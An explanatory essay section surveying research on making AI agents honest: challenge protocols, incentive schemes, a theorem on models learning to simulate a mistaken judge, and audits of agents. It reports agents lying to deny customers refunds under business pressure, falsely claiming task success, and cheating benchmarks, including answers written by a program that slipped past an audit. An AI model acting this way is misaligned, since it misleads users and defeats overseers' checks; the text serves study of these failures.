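If 3% of honestly produced results contained errors, a check would cost 1 and earn 3 on average, so challengers would check everything and deliberate cheating would be unprofitable. But honest solvers would lose an average of 3 per result for their mistakes, and would probably add this to their prices.

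### The verifier's dilemma

Designers of blockchains, the shared digital ledgers on which such protocols run, use the term "verifier's dilemma" for the problem that checking stops being worthwhile once errors are rare.

Shi and Joo propose subsidising some challengers so that they investigate results whether or not they expect a profit. A subsidised challenger is in effect an accuser who commits in advance to investigating. In the example above, checking slightly more than one result in six would deter all deliberate cheating and cost only about 0.17 per result.

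However, a challenger who receives the same subsidy for finding nothing can also skip the work. The operator could test for this by planting false results and seeing whether challengers report them, though Shi and Joo do not propose it. Planted results would also give unsubsidised challengers a reason to check. If 1% of results were planted and catching one earned a prize of 100, a check costing 1 would recover its cost on average, even if no solver cheated.

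The verifiers can also be wrong. If they are AI models that share a blind spot, each appeal may go to another verifier that has it, and a challenger who is right may lose the bond. Shi and Joo recognise this danger and ask for diverse, independent verifiers, but adding verifiers does not by itself make their errors independent.

*Operator* contains no experiments. Shi and Joo mention UMA and Polymarket as existing systems that use economic incentives to resolve ambiguous questions, but they don't report how often people dispute claims there or how often the disputes are justified. Without those figures, we can't tell whether challengers would mostly check claims before disputing them or mostly guess.

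### Whose money is at stake

A solver's bond belongs to the person or company that runs the agent. The risk of losing it gives the owner a reason to choose a more reliable model or review its work, but losing the bond doesn't change what the model writes unless something connects the two.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) sets three conditions for a real incentive. The user must be able to set it and the agent must be able to observe it beforehand, it must depend on verified results rather than the agent's own report, and it must change what the agent can do or receives. Promising a bonus in a prompt does not meet these conditions.

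Su compared incentives described in a prompt with changes to an agent's actual resources, using two models and 60 tasks in 240 runs. The experiment measured task success rather than honesty. The descriptions had no detectable effect on success rates (p = 0.62). A policy that allocated resources to the agents raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The agents may have improved because they had more computing power, not because they worked harder to earn it.

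Other models have responded to payoffs described in a prompt. In *LieCraft*, some models defected at different rates when the reward for a correct accusation changed. Yang and colleagues found that a warning about penalties reduced fabrication by two of the models they tested. Describing a fine in the prompt may therefore affect some models, but an owner who has posted a real bond would have to test whether it affects the model they use.

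### Rewarding true answers in training

Training connects a payoff to a model more directly. Developers adjust the model to make rewarded answers more likely, which works whether or not the model has desires.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, ask when such rewards produce honesty. They call an answer truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the model considers most likely. If a model is capable enough and has enough information to guess correctly, its honest answers are also truthful. A judge who knows the facts can then reward honesty by rewarding truthful answers, without finding out what the model believes.

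A judge who makes mistakes can undermine an incentive for honesty. Suppose a model must say whether each of 100 programs is correct, and the engineer marking its answers always overlooks one kind of bug, which affects 20 of the programs. A model that honestly reports those bugs scores 80 points, while one that predicts what the engineer will think scores 100. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a model can learn to predict a judge's mistakes, every model that performs optimally under that judge's rewards will simulate the judge.

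Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer misgraded 20 of the 100 answers at random, no model could predict which ones, and the true answer would still earn the most on average. The harm therefore depends on whether the judge's errors follow a pattern, as well as how many there are.

Leaving out the 20 difficult programs does not solve the problem, because the honest model and the simulator would both earn 80 out of 80 and the rewards would favour neither. They would differ only later, when somebody asked about a program with the bug the engineer overlooks. Friedl and colleagues show that in such a case training may produce the simulator even though every mark was correct.

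The word "impossibility" in the title means that certainty is impossible. The theorem does not estimate how likely a simulator is, and it assumes that training does not favour any one model among those that perform equally well. It applies only to feedback based on a model's behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback that uses the model's internal workings.

Training has improved honesty in a setting where the truth was unusually easy to establish. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* tested 18 models on cases where written rules determined what a customer was owed, such as a refund. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it knew the answer, then gave it a business reason to deny the customer's claim, without telling it to lie. The models lied in about a quarter of these cases on average, with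 rates ranging from zero for GPT-5.5 to more than half for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When the prompt told them to lie, the average rose to about 69%, while GPT-5.5 stayed at zero.

The researchers also trained a few open-weight models on honest examples chosen from several sampled dialogues, which significantly reduced lying under the business incentive. Training that rewarded successful deception did not clearly increase lying under that incentive, but it made lies more successful in dialogues without the incentive. A developer who only counted lies could miss this change.

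### Adding more checks

If one judge is unreliable, a developer can use several. Su derives a limit on how many false claims can then escape detection. If check 1 catches a share s₁ of false claims, check 2 a share s₂, and so on, the chance that all K checks miss a false claim is

(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

Three checks that each catch 70% of false claims would together miss only 0.3³, or 2.7%. Su concludes that at most 2.7% of claims can be profitably false, provided the penalty for a detected false claim at least cancels the gain from it.

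The 30% limit applies to undetected false claims as a share of all claims, so it can be met even when most of the claims a user accepts are false. Suppose an agent fails at 900 of 1,000 tasks, claims success every time and faces one check that catches 70% of false claims. The check misses 270 false claims, which is 27% of all claims and within the limit. But the user accepts only 370 claims, these 270 and the 100 true ones, so 73% of the accepted claims are false.

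The penalty affects whether an agent would lie this often. As with the alarms in the accusation game, a single 70% check deters lying if L = G, but no imperfect check does if L = 0.

The calculation also requires the checks to fail independently. Three models that all miss the same 30% of lies would still miss 30% when combined. And Su's limit leaves out honest claims that a check wrongly flags. If each of three independent checks flags 5% of true claims, and one flag is enough for an accusation, 14% of honest reports would lead to a false accusation. With ten checks, 40% would. A rule that required two flags would accuse fewer honest agents but miss more lies.

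Su reports that the full incentive scheme reduced the share of claimed successes that were false from 33% to 12% in a simulation. Su specified how the simulated agents respond to incentives, so the result cannot show how a real language model would respond.

### Auditing what agents say they did

A deployed agent often reports on its own work, and in some cases a computer can establish whether the report is true. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, audited five agents on a benchmark of professional tasks. They ran the benchmark's grading program again on the files each agent had saved and compared the result with the agent's final message. On the 97 tasks where they could do this, they found the following numbers of false claims of success:

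| Agent | Confirmed false claims | With evidence of a concrete defect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55 | 26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40 | 38 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 35 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 | 15 |

The remaining claims were mostly exaggerations, such as saying that all checks had passed when the agent's own figures fell short. Sediqin and colleagues call the confirmed claims lies, but acknowledge that the audit cannot show whether the agent knew they were false. Some may have been honest mistakes, which are not lies under Sobel's definition.

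The benchmark gives a failed agent the same score whether it admits the failure or claims success, so L is zero. The audit does not change the score either, so it would act as a penalty only if somebody used its results to choose between agents or to train them.

Sediqin and colleagues also looked for cases in which an agent passed without doing the work. They traced whether its answers came from a computation, from the material it had received or from no identifiable source. When the origin remained unclear, a language model voted three times on whether the agent had cheated. The researchers required at least two votes for cheating because they preferred missing a cheat to accusing an honest agent. They reviewed all 63 findings of cheating against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol by hand and upheld every one.

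Only 19 of 84 recorded passes survived all the checks. Another 50 were rejected because the grading program did not confirm the pass or the agent's results varied across five repeated runs, neither of which shows that the agent was dishonest. The checks for cheating and false claims removed the remaining 15. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, 76 of 180 passes survived, and unstable results were the main reason for rejection.

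Sediqin and colleagues tested how much cheating the audit missed by inserting correct answers into runs it had cleared. The audit flagged 36 of 38 answers that had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 that a program had written out. This is the kind of predictable mistake that Friedl and colleagues warn about. A developer who rewarded agents for passing this audit would also reward them for using a program to write out an invented answer.
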